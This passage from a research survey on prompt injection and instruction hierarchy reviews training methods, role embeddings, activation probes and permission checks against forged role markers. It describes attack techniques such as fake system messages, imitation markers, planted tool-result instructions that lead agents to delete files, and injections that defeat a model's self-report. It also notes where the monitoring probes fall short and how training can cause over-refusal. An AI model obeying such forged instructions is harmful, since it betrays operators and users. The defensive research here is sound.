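| Other imitation markers | 0 | 36.2 | 100 |

Neither version had learned to look for the latest genuine marker, because a model that followed that rule would score 100% in every row. Each version did generalise perfectly to new forgeries of the kind it had trained on, so anyone who tested only that kind would have wrongly concluded that the model had learned to identify sources.

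The version trained on markers rejected every imitation marker, including imitations of its own model family's markers. But when a tool result contained text that read like a user message and had no marker, it still attributed the text to the user. It may have learned only that text after a fake marker belongs to the tool, which doesn't help when there is no fake marker.

This result comes from one model after fairly light fine-tuning, and Edelman and colleagues report no version trained on both kinds at once. They accept that future models may resist these forgeries if developers add them to the training data, but they question whether more examples would teach the right rule or just cover more cases.

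### IH-Challenge

Training on IH-Challenge, the dataset OpenAI released in March 2026, gave much more encouraging results. OpenAI designed it to address three ways training on conflicts can go wrong. A model may understand which instruction takes precedence but fail because the instructions are hard to carry out. The model that grades the replies may make mistakes. And the trained model may learn to refuse everything. Guo and colleagues give an example of a grading error in which a system prompt asked for a lowercase label and a lower-ranked message asked for a capital letter. The model correctly wrote "positive", but the grader scored the exchange as a win for the attacker.

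Each task therefore consists of an easy instruction in a higher-ranked message, such as to include the word "kiwi", a short program that checks the reply, and a blank for a lower-ranked message. During training, another model fills in the blank by writing an attack, testing whether it makes the current version of the trained model fail, and revising it within a fixed number of tries. The attacking model never changes, but its attacks get harder because the trained model keeps improving. Some tasks combine up to six instructions. Others contain a harmless request worded to look forbidden, and the model fails if it refuses.

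Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini with this method and called the result GPT-5-Mini-R. They measured robustness as the share of conflicts in which the reply satisfied the higher-ranked instruction. Averaged over 16 benchmarks, robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1%.

The researchers also recruited 127 people to attack the models on IH-Challenge tasks and offered a shared bounty, usually $510, for each combination of model and task type. The attackers could keep revising their messages. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against GPT-5-Mini-R, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained model (an average of 52, versus 33). When a second copy of GPT-5-Mini-R checked each reply for violations, their success rate fell to 7.1%.

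One held-out test, Impersonation, covers a user who imitates the system. In the published example, the user presents lines in their own message as further system instructions that outrank the original ones, using labels and an official tone but no copied reserved markers. Guo and colleagues report a significant gain on this test after training.

That is good evidence that training can help against this sort of forgery, though the held-out attack may not have been entirely new to the model. The attacking model was told to try many strategies and could have invented fake system messages. One attack, which the paper prints for another purpose, contains an imaginary conversation that includes a system line.

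The training made the model's replies slightly worse on two measures. GPT-5-Mini-R's replies beat those of o1, an older OpenAI model, 66% of the time, down from 71% before the training, and a score meant to reflect users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Results on science and mathematics questions stayed about the same.

The training also left some weaknesses. The team took a version of GPT-5 without safety training and rewarded it for breaking GPT-5-Mini-R, which stayed fixed. The attacker's success rate started low and rose as it trained. Adding the second model as a monitor slowed the increase.

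### What the gains could consist of

A higher robustness score doesn't by itself show that a model has learned to rank sources, because a model that refuses too much can also score higher. When Guo and colleagues left out the tasks that penalise needless refusal, average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, while helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

The full dataset largely prevents that shortcut, but it may allow another. In the published examples, the higher-ranked instruction comes first and the hostile text comes later. A model could earn most of the reward by following the first message and resisting anything that contradicts it, without using the role markers. Penalising refusals doesn't prevent this, because a model using this shortcut would still comply with harmless requests, which don't contradict the first message. None of the four kinds of task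 the paper describes rewards a model for obeying a genuine late message from the operator that looks like an attack.

The scores for different pairs of roles also suggest that the model became more resistant to users rather than better at sorting messages by role. On a set of conversations from earlier human attacks, robustness rose from 84% to 95% for conflicts between system and user, and from 83% to 95% for conflicts between developer and user, but stayed at 86% for conflicts between system and developer. Better sorting by role should presumably have improved all three scores. However, conflicts between system and developer may just be rarer in the training data or harder to resolve.

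### Training models to reason about conflicts

Another approach is to train the model to think about its instructions before it follows them. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) took about 7,200 tasks whose system prompts set a checkable rule, such as a required number of highlighted sections. They had Claude rewrite half of the user messages to conflict with the rule. They also added a reminder to the system prompt for the model to work out how the two messages relate and give the system prompt precedence. As in IH-Challenge, a program checked the answers and the model learned from the resulting reward.

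The table shows how accurately five models handled conflicts in IHEval, a separate benchmark, in percent. All of them wrote out their reasoning.

| Model | No reminder | Reminder | Reminder and training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B | 32.1 | 34.3 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.8 | 46.5 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.7 | 47.8 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.1 | 91.0 | 92.5 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 20.2 | 20.0 | 38.3 |

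For the smaller models, most of the gain came from training. Conflicts in the training data and written reasoning both mattered. Qwen3-8B reached only 54.0% when trained without the conflicts and 45.3% when trained without the reasoning. The newest and largest model gained almost 20 points from the reminder and less than two from training. Evidently, it could already resolve most of these conflicts when prompted to look for them.

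This method trains models to rank instructions by source more directly than it trains them to identify the source. Zheng and colleagues print a sample of reasoning in which the model writes that the system prompt requires a list of verbs and the user wants a translation, then decides in favour of the system prompt. It takes the roles as given, so if it attributed a forged message to the wrong source, its reasoning would help the forger. Written reasoning had that effect on Qwen3-8B in Zhan and colleagues' experiment.

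The gains also carried over unevenly to other kinds of conflict. The training examples were single exchanges between system and user, yet Qwen3-8B's accuracy on conflicts in longer conversations rose from 40.6% with the reminder alone to 84.5% after training. On conflicts involving tools, which the training data didn't cover, it rose only from 33.3% to 38.7%. A general habit of checking who wrote an instruction would probably have produced a larger gain there, although the reminder mentioned only the system and the user.

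In one of the printed failures, the system prompt told the trained Qwen3-8B to grant access only if the user entered the right password. The user entered no password but said that the correct one had been entered. The model wrote in its reasoning that the user had "already confirmed" the password, and granted access. It had correctly attributed the claim to the user, so better attribution wouldn't have helped. It failed because it accepted the user's word on something the operator had told it to check.

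### Skill or shortcut?

GPT-5-Mini-R withstood most of the attacks that people improvised against it. Its training also seems to have helped with instructions planted in tool output, where its score on a fixed internal test rose from 44% to 100%. The model is unlikely to have done all this by memorising attacks, which is how Ye and colleagues suspect many current defences work. Training taught Qwen3.5-27B to reject every forgery of one kind but left it with no defence against the other.

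These results are compatible because the experiments tested different abilities. To do well on IH-Challenge, a model has to keep following an early instruction despite later text meant to override it, which it can do without knowing who wrote the later text. This skill is useful when a user forges a system message, since the operator's real instructions normally come first.

A strong attachment to the first message is much less useful when a tool result imitates the user. Real and forged user requests both arrive late, and the forged one may not conflict with the system prompt. If the operator has no rule about field names, for example, a fake user message asking for snake_case doesn't contradict any earlier instruction. The perfect score on tool output is not conclusive, because those attacks aimed at harmful actions, such as sending malicious emails, which a model can recognise by their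 content. Attachment to the first message would also cause problems for an operator who legitimately changes the rules partway through a conversation.

Training has made models better at upholding higher-ranked instructions, and the improvement extends well beyond the attacks they trained on. The evidence that training improves attribution is much weaker. The Qwen experiment is the more direct test of attribution, because the model answers a question about the source and doesn't have to choose between instructions, but it covers only one model.

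Wang and colleagues' test with GPT-3.5 suggests how to separate the two readings. Let $g$ be the share of trials in which a model follows an instruction from the genuine higher-ranked channel, and $f$ the share in which it follows the same words from a lower-ranked channel with forged cues around them. The model's sensitivity to the source is

$$
g - f
$$

Learning to check the source should lower only $f$, whereas learning to distrust certain text lowers both. GPT-3.5's sensitivity fell from 26 points to 0.6 if every non-refusal counts as following the instruction, but that test had no forged cues.

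The real and forged copies must appear at the same point in the conversation, or the model could tell them apart by position. For example, the system prompt could specify camelCase, and a message halfway through the conversation could change this to snake_case. That message would be a real system message in one version and a user's imitation of one in the other. The model's chat template would have to allow late system messages. A parallel test could compare a real user's request with the same request forged in a tool result.

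The researchers would then train the model on some kinds of forgery, such as official wording, and measure $g - f$ on others, such as imitation markers. The gap would be large on both if the model had learned to check the source, but only on the kind it had trained on if it had learned a new shortcut, as with the two versions of Qwen. The researchers would also ask the model separately who wrote the message, to find out whether a low $f$ came from correct attribution or from reluctance to follow the instruction.

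GPT-5-Mini-R is an internal model, but OpenAI has released the dataset, so others could run this experiment on an open-weight model before and after training on it. They could also add examples that IH-Challenge seems to lack, which require the model to obey a genuine late instruction that looks suspicious and ignore an identical forgery. If the gap stayed small even then, the training examples would no longer be the most likely cause, and researchers could next examine how weakly the input marks each token's role.

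## Can authority be tied to something that text cannot imitate?

The software that serves a model builds its input from a list of messages, so it always has a record of which channel each word came through. Only the role markers pass this information to the model, because every other token gets the same input vector whichever message it appears in. The software could instead attach the role to every token. It could also check the model's attribution against its own record, or permit and block actions regardless of that attribution.

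### A role for every token

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, added a second vector, called a role embedding, to each token's usual one. If $x_m$ is the $m$-th token and $h_m$ its role, the model receives

$$
e_m = E^{\text{token}}[x_m] + E^{\text{role}}[h_m]
$$

The default roles are system, user, outside data and the model's own output. The software fills in $h_m$. Someone who plants a convincing user message in a tool result chooses every $x_m$ in it, but each $h_m$ still marks the text as data. With vectors of 4,096 numbers, four roles need only 16,384 new parameters.

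Edelman and colleagues note that the researchers who proposed role embeddings and similar changes reported better resistance to injections but didn't test forged reserved tokens. Wu and colleagues did test a similar attack, in which the data ends with a fake answer to the user's request, followed by a plain-text label for the user and a new instruction to print a certain word. The table shows the percentage of these attacks that Llama-2-13B, a model from 2023, resisted. Its columns show how the template marked the messages and whether the model had role embeddings.

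| Training data | Text labels | Text labels, embeddings | Reserved tokens | Reserved tokens, embeddings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 4.8 | 5.3 | 7.2 | 40.4 |
| Including attacks | 70.2 | 81.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

With ordinary training and text labels, role embeddings made almost no difference. Every token of the forged message was marked with its true role, and the model followed the message anyway. Combining the embeddings with reserved tokens helped much more, for reasons that are unclear, but the forgery still worked about 60% of the time. Training on attacks stopped the forgery completely without any embeddings, as long as the template used reserved tokens. That training included fake answers followed by new instructions, so the test was close to what the model had been trained on.

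A role embedding therefore makes the true role available to the model, but ordinary training does no more to make the model use the embedding than to make it use the role markers.

Another experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests that training can change this. They tested Llama-3-8B against a simpler attack, sometimes deliberately giving outside data the user's embedding. After training on mostly ordinary conversations, the model resisted 64.4% of attacks without embeddings, 82.2% with correct ones and 76.4% with wrong ones. The wrong embeddings still produced two-thirds of the gain, so most of it can't have come from telling users and data apart. After training that included attacks, the figures were 83.7%, 87.0% and 76.9%. The model now did worse with wrong embeddings than with none, as one would expect if it had started to rely on them. The test had only 208 cases, so the smaller differences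 mean little.

### Rotating the data

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, distinguish only instructions from data. They leave the vectors of instructions alone. For data, they split each vector into pairs of numbers and turn every pair by 90 degrees:

$$
(a, b) \mapsto (-b, a)
$$

The method rotates each token's instruction vector by 90 degrees to get its data vector, so a pair of coordinates (0.3, 0.8) becomes (−0.8, 0.3). The rotation keeps the lengths of the vectors and the angles between any two data tokens, so it preserves the relations between words that the model has already learned. The method adds no parameters.

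The researchers fine-tuned six base models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on ordinary instructions that included no attacks. To measure separation, they placed an unrelated instruction either among the instructions or in the data. A model scores well if it follows the instruction in the first case and ignores it in the second. This score is similar to the difference $g - f$ proposed in the previous section, but the test has no forged cues. Rotation raised the score by 12 to 44 percentage points over models that had only reserved tokens and a prompt explaining which part was data, and the models stayed about as useful.

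The effect on attacks was smaller. The average attack success rate fell from 45.6% to 28.1% in a set of tests taken from Wu and colleagues, which presumably includes their forged labels. The drop was less than one percentage point on Llama 2 7B and 39 points on Qwen3-8B, though results for the ordinary version of Qwen3-8B varied widely between runs.

Zverev and colleagues also ran a causal test, which the role-probe work lacked. In 1,000 cases with a planted instruction, they gave that instruction the unrotated vectors and changed nothing else. The model followed it almost twice as often, so the rotation caused some of the resistance.

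Wu and colleagues' method did poorly in the same comparison. In their own tests on Llama-2-13B, role embeddings had lowered average attack success from 49.4% to 33.7%. Zverev and colleagues, using the same base model but a different training set, found a drop from 45.3% to only 44.2%. They partly explain the poor result with a test on Llama 3.1 8B. A simple classifier could perfectly separate instructions from data in the first layer under either method. In later layers, it did little better with an added vector than on an ordinary model, but it still did better with rotation. Still, the benefit Wu and colleagues reported is a weak basis for a security claim, because it almost vanished when another group tested the method.

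Zverev and colleagues write that fixing roles in this way prevents outside text from using delimiters to hijack a role. The text can't change its assigned role, but the model may still follow instructions in the text, as it did in more than a quarter of the tests.

A strict split between instructions and data also suits some products better than others. An email client should treat every email as data, but a coding assistant may need to follow a naming rule in the project's configuration file. If the software marks that file as data and the training works, the assistant becomes less likely to follow the rule. Someone would have to specify which files can contain instructions for the assistant to follow. Zverev and colleagues tested only single exchanges, so their results provide little evidence about a forged user turn in the middle of a long conversation.

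### Gaps and separate streams

Models also receive a position number for each token. Wang and colleagues found that their fine-tuned model gave special status to the first few tokens. According to Edelman and colleagues, Wang's group proposed leaving gaps in the position numbers between messages. If a system prompt ends at position 200, for example, the user's message might begin at 700. The software assigns the numbers, so text inside a tool result can't produce a gap. But a gap shows only that a new message has begun, so the model still has to read the role from the marker. It may also still treat an imitation marker as a boundary, even where there is no gap.

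*Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) goes further and gives each role its own stream of tokens, which the model reads in parallel. A tool's output stays in the tool stream, however many markers it contains.

The researchers rebuilt a standard set of instructions in this form and trained models of two sizes on it, with no attacks in the training data. Separate streams lowered the attack success rate on nearly every benchmark at both sizes. They conclude that the separation "prevents injected instructions from overriding system-level behavior", but this is too strong because the results only show a lower success rate. A model could still act on a sentence in the wrong stream because it sounds like a request. Forged markers would be an obvious test, since a model that had learned to rely on the streams should ignore them.

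### Checking the model's attribution

If the model doesn't reliably use the true role, the software can try to find out which role the model has assigned to a piece of text and compare it with the true one. A mismatch is a sign of forgery, or at least of a mistake.

The simplest check is to ask the model who sent a passage, but an injection can dictate the answer, as Edelman and colleagues showed on Gemma 4 31B. On Qwen3.5-27B, the same technique cut detection from 100% to 25%. The model's answer is itself text, influenced by everything the model has read, including the forgery. Asking about every passage would also take a lot of computation.

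They therefore trained role probes, which read the activations directly. The training conversations contain no attacks. They use the model's real chat template, but every message consists of random tokens, so only the genuine markers and the order of turns distinguish a user's message from a tool result. The probe learns to predict whether a token belongs to a tool result from the activations of all the model's layers.

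Once trained, the probe reads real tool results. If the model has taken part of one for a user's message, the activations there should resemble those of user messages, and the probe should notice. Let $p_t$ be its estimate that token $t$ is not tool output. The score of a tool result is

$$
s = \max_t \, p_t
$$

and the software flags the result if $s$ exceeds a threshold. Taking the maximum prevents an attacker from diluting the forgery. Suppose 20 forged tokens score 0.9 and another 980 tokens score 0.02. The average is below 0.04, which looks harmless, but the maximum is 0.9.

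Ye and colleagues also used neutral wording, but they trained their probes on single messages rather than on conversations in which the speaker keeps changing. A forgery makes the speaker seem to change in the middle of a tool result, so whole conversations are probably closer to the task. Edelman and colleagues trained 264 probes in the older style and used the test results to pick the best one for each model. Even with that advantage, the older probes did clearly worse.

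The tests covered false positive rates from zero to 1%. Low rates matter because, at 1%, an agent that reads 500 tool results a day would get five false alarms. On both Gemma and Qwen, the new probes caught more than 99% of forgeries with no false alarms in 2,156 clean samples. They also caught every forgery that told the model how to answer questions about sources.

Zero false alarms in 2,156 samples is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.14%, or roughly five a week for the same agent. The best threshold also depends on the test data, so it may do worse on other data. The researchers left out forgeries that never fooled the model in eight attempts, which removed almost half of the simpler testbed's cases for Gemma. That is reasonable, because a forgery that never works does no harm, but it means the 99% applies to cases where the model's confusion is likely to be most obvious.

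Probes trained directly on injections also did worse, but they had only 800 training conversations, compared with more than 86,000 for the role probes, which may explain part of the gap. The role probes still have a practical advantage, because anyone can generate random conversations to train them without guessing what the next attack will look like.

The method can't detect an injection that impersonates no one, such as Leong's casual note from a colleague, which got ten models to delete files. A model can correctly attribute such a note to its saved memory and still follow it. Its attribution then matches the software's record, so the probe finds no mismatch. In the earlier formula for attack success, the detector reduces the damage from $m$, the chance of misattribution, but not from $l$, the chance that a model obeys text it has correctly attributed to a tool.

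The probe also distinguishes tool output from everything else, so it wouldn't flag a user who imitates the system prompt. Detecting that would require a probe for system text, and Ye and colleagues' results suggest that on at least one model such a probe would respond mainly to position. The tests also don't include an attacker who searches for text that deceives the model but not the probe.

Only the company or person running a model can read its activations, so a business that rents a commercial model has to rely on the provider to do this. Anthropic uses linear probes to detect and flag injected instructions for Claude Opus 5, according to Edelman and colleagues, who cite the model's system card. A probe for injected instructions in general could also catch some that don't impersonate anyone.

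### Permission that no text can grant

A detector may miss a forgery, and a model may follow a planted instruction even when it correctly identifies the source. In either case, an application can limit the damage by using ordinary software to check permissions before carrying out any action the model requests.

Take an office assistant that can change its user's own calendar but only read the team's. Ana pastes a notice, headed as company policy, under which assistants may move team meetings to the afternoon. The notice is false, but the model believes it and asks the calendar tool to move Tuesday's meeting from ten to two. The tool applies a simple rule:

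$$
\text{execute the call} \iff (u, a, r) \in P
$$

Here $u$ is the person logged in, $a$ the action, $r$ the calendar and $P$ the operator's list of permitted combinations. The login supplies "Ana", and the model's call supplies "edit" and "team calendar". That combination isn't on the list, so the tool refuses and the meeting stays at ten.

The notice influenced $a$ and $r$ by persuading the model to make the call. It could not influence $u$ or $P$, however it was worded, because the tool never reads it. The model may still treat Ana as having the right to move the meeting, and may even tell her that she does. Abbas and Xu describe a false developer who convinced two chat models but, by those models' own account, gained no permissions. They also conclude that a conversation should never create or change authorisation.

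Leong built and tested a system of this kind for an agent that deletes files. The software issues a permit for a specific folder before it calls the model, and never shows the model the permit. When the model outputs a delete request, the software compares its path with the permit.

GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro deleted no files outside a permitted folder. When there was no permit, the software blocked all 123 deletions that the models attempted after reading a planted request. When there was a permit, it blocked all 83 attempts to delete something outside the folder. In 34 of those 83, the path went through a shortcut inside the folder that led out of it. An earlier version of the check, which looked only at how the path was written, would have allowed all 34. So ordinary software can also treat appearance as authority, but here a programmer could fix the error by having the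 software look up where the path led.

These results follow from how the code works, and Leong presents them as a test of its correctness, not as an estimate of how well it would resist a determined attacker. For example, someone who stole a permit could still use it.

### Signed text and wanted actions

Leong's system also tries to keep forged records away from the model. Every legitimate record in the agent's memory carries a code that the software computes from the record's text and a secret key. Changing the text makes the code wrong, and an attacker without the key can't produce a valid one. The software checks records before the model sees them, and it rejected all 750 that had no valid code, had expired or had already been used.

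Signing memory records comes closest to a policy heading that text can't imitate, but a valid code proves only which program stored the record. If a program saves incoming emails to memory and signs each one, an email with a planted instruction gets a genuine signature too. And if the software signs only memory records, a forger can put the instruction in a tool result instead.

Leong tested a planted instruction that had a valid signature and asked for a deletion inside the permitted folder. The agent carried it out in 31 of 42 trials. The number rose to 36 when Leong raised a limit on output length that had been cutting off some of Claude's calls. The signature check and the permission check both worked correctly, but nobody had wanted the deletion.

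The same thing can happen with Ana's calendar. Suppose a tool result imitates her and asks the assistant to move her dentist's appointment. If the assistant complies, its call contains her login, an edit and her own calendar. That combination is on the list, so the tool moves the appointment. The operator could require Ana to press a button before each change, which text can't do for her. But she would also have to press it for every genuine request, and after a few dozen she may stop reading what she approves.

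Removing forged text doesn't always stop the unwanted action either. In another experiment, Leong gave 37 models prepared conversations and replaced unsigned text with a notice that verification had failed. The average attack success rate fell from 45.2% to 2.5%, and to zero where the planted text had been in a memory record or a tool result. The remaining cases came from a few models that called the deletion tool even without the planted instruction. In one scenario, GPT-4.1-mini did so every time after an otherwise harmless conversation and a general request to go ahead with scheduled maintenance, so a permission check would still have been needed to block the call.

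Strict checks can also stop an agent from doing legitimate work. In a test that sorted requests by source, full enforcement reduced attack success from 18.5% to zero, but it also blocked every legitimate request for a privileged action from a user or a tool.

### Fixing the steps in advance

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, which also places the protection outside the model. As Leong describes it, CaMeL separates control flow (the steps an agent takes) from data flow (the values that pass between those steps). Untrusted data can't alter the program the agent runs, and further rules govern what each tool may do with the data.

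Suppose Ana asks her assistant to read an email and add the meeting it mentions to her calendar. Her request determines the steps of the program: open the email, find the time, create the entry. The email can supply the time, but if it also contains a forged message from Ana asking the assistant to cancel her other appointments, that message can't add a cancellation to the program, even if the model believes Ana wrote it.

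But the email still supplies the value, so if it gives three o'clock for a meeting at two, the program enters three. The protection also depends on the request being specific. If Ana asks the assistant to do whatever the email requires, the email has to determine some of the steps, and protection must come mostly from the rules on individual tools. Leong argues that methods that track data in this way, like his own system, can't tell a permitted action that someone wanted from one that an attacker induced through a trusted source.

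### When the reply is the harm

A permission check needs an action to intercept, but many instructions concern only what the model writes. Some of these instructions can be tested exactly. If an operator requires camelCase, a short program can reject any reply containing account_id, whether the model used snake_case because of a forged policy or by mistake. Testing is harder when the rule has exceptions. If the operator lets users choose another style, the program has to determine whether the user asked for one. The software's record shows which message contains the words "use snake_case", but not whether the user meant them as a request or was quoting an old manual.

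No such test exists for tone or advice. Suppose the cooking assistant searches the web for a salad dressing, finds a page containing a false operator notice with an instruction to recommend a certain brand of olive oil, and recommends it. No tool has changed anything, the reply is about food, and the brand may be good. The operator can't practically maintain a list of permitted opinions about olive oil.

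A second model could review the reply, but if it reads the same page, it may make the same mistake. The software could instead show it only the operator's real instructions and the finished reply. Without the page, the second model can't be misled by the false notice, but it also can't tell whether the recommendation came from that notice or from a fair comparison of oils. Only the first model saw both the page and the task. If it mistook the notice for the operator's, the user gets an advertisement as the assistant's own advice and has no reason to discount it.
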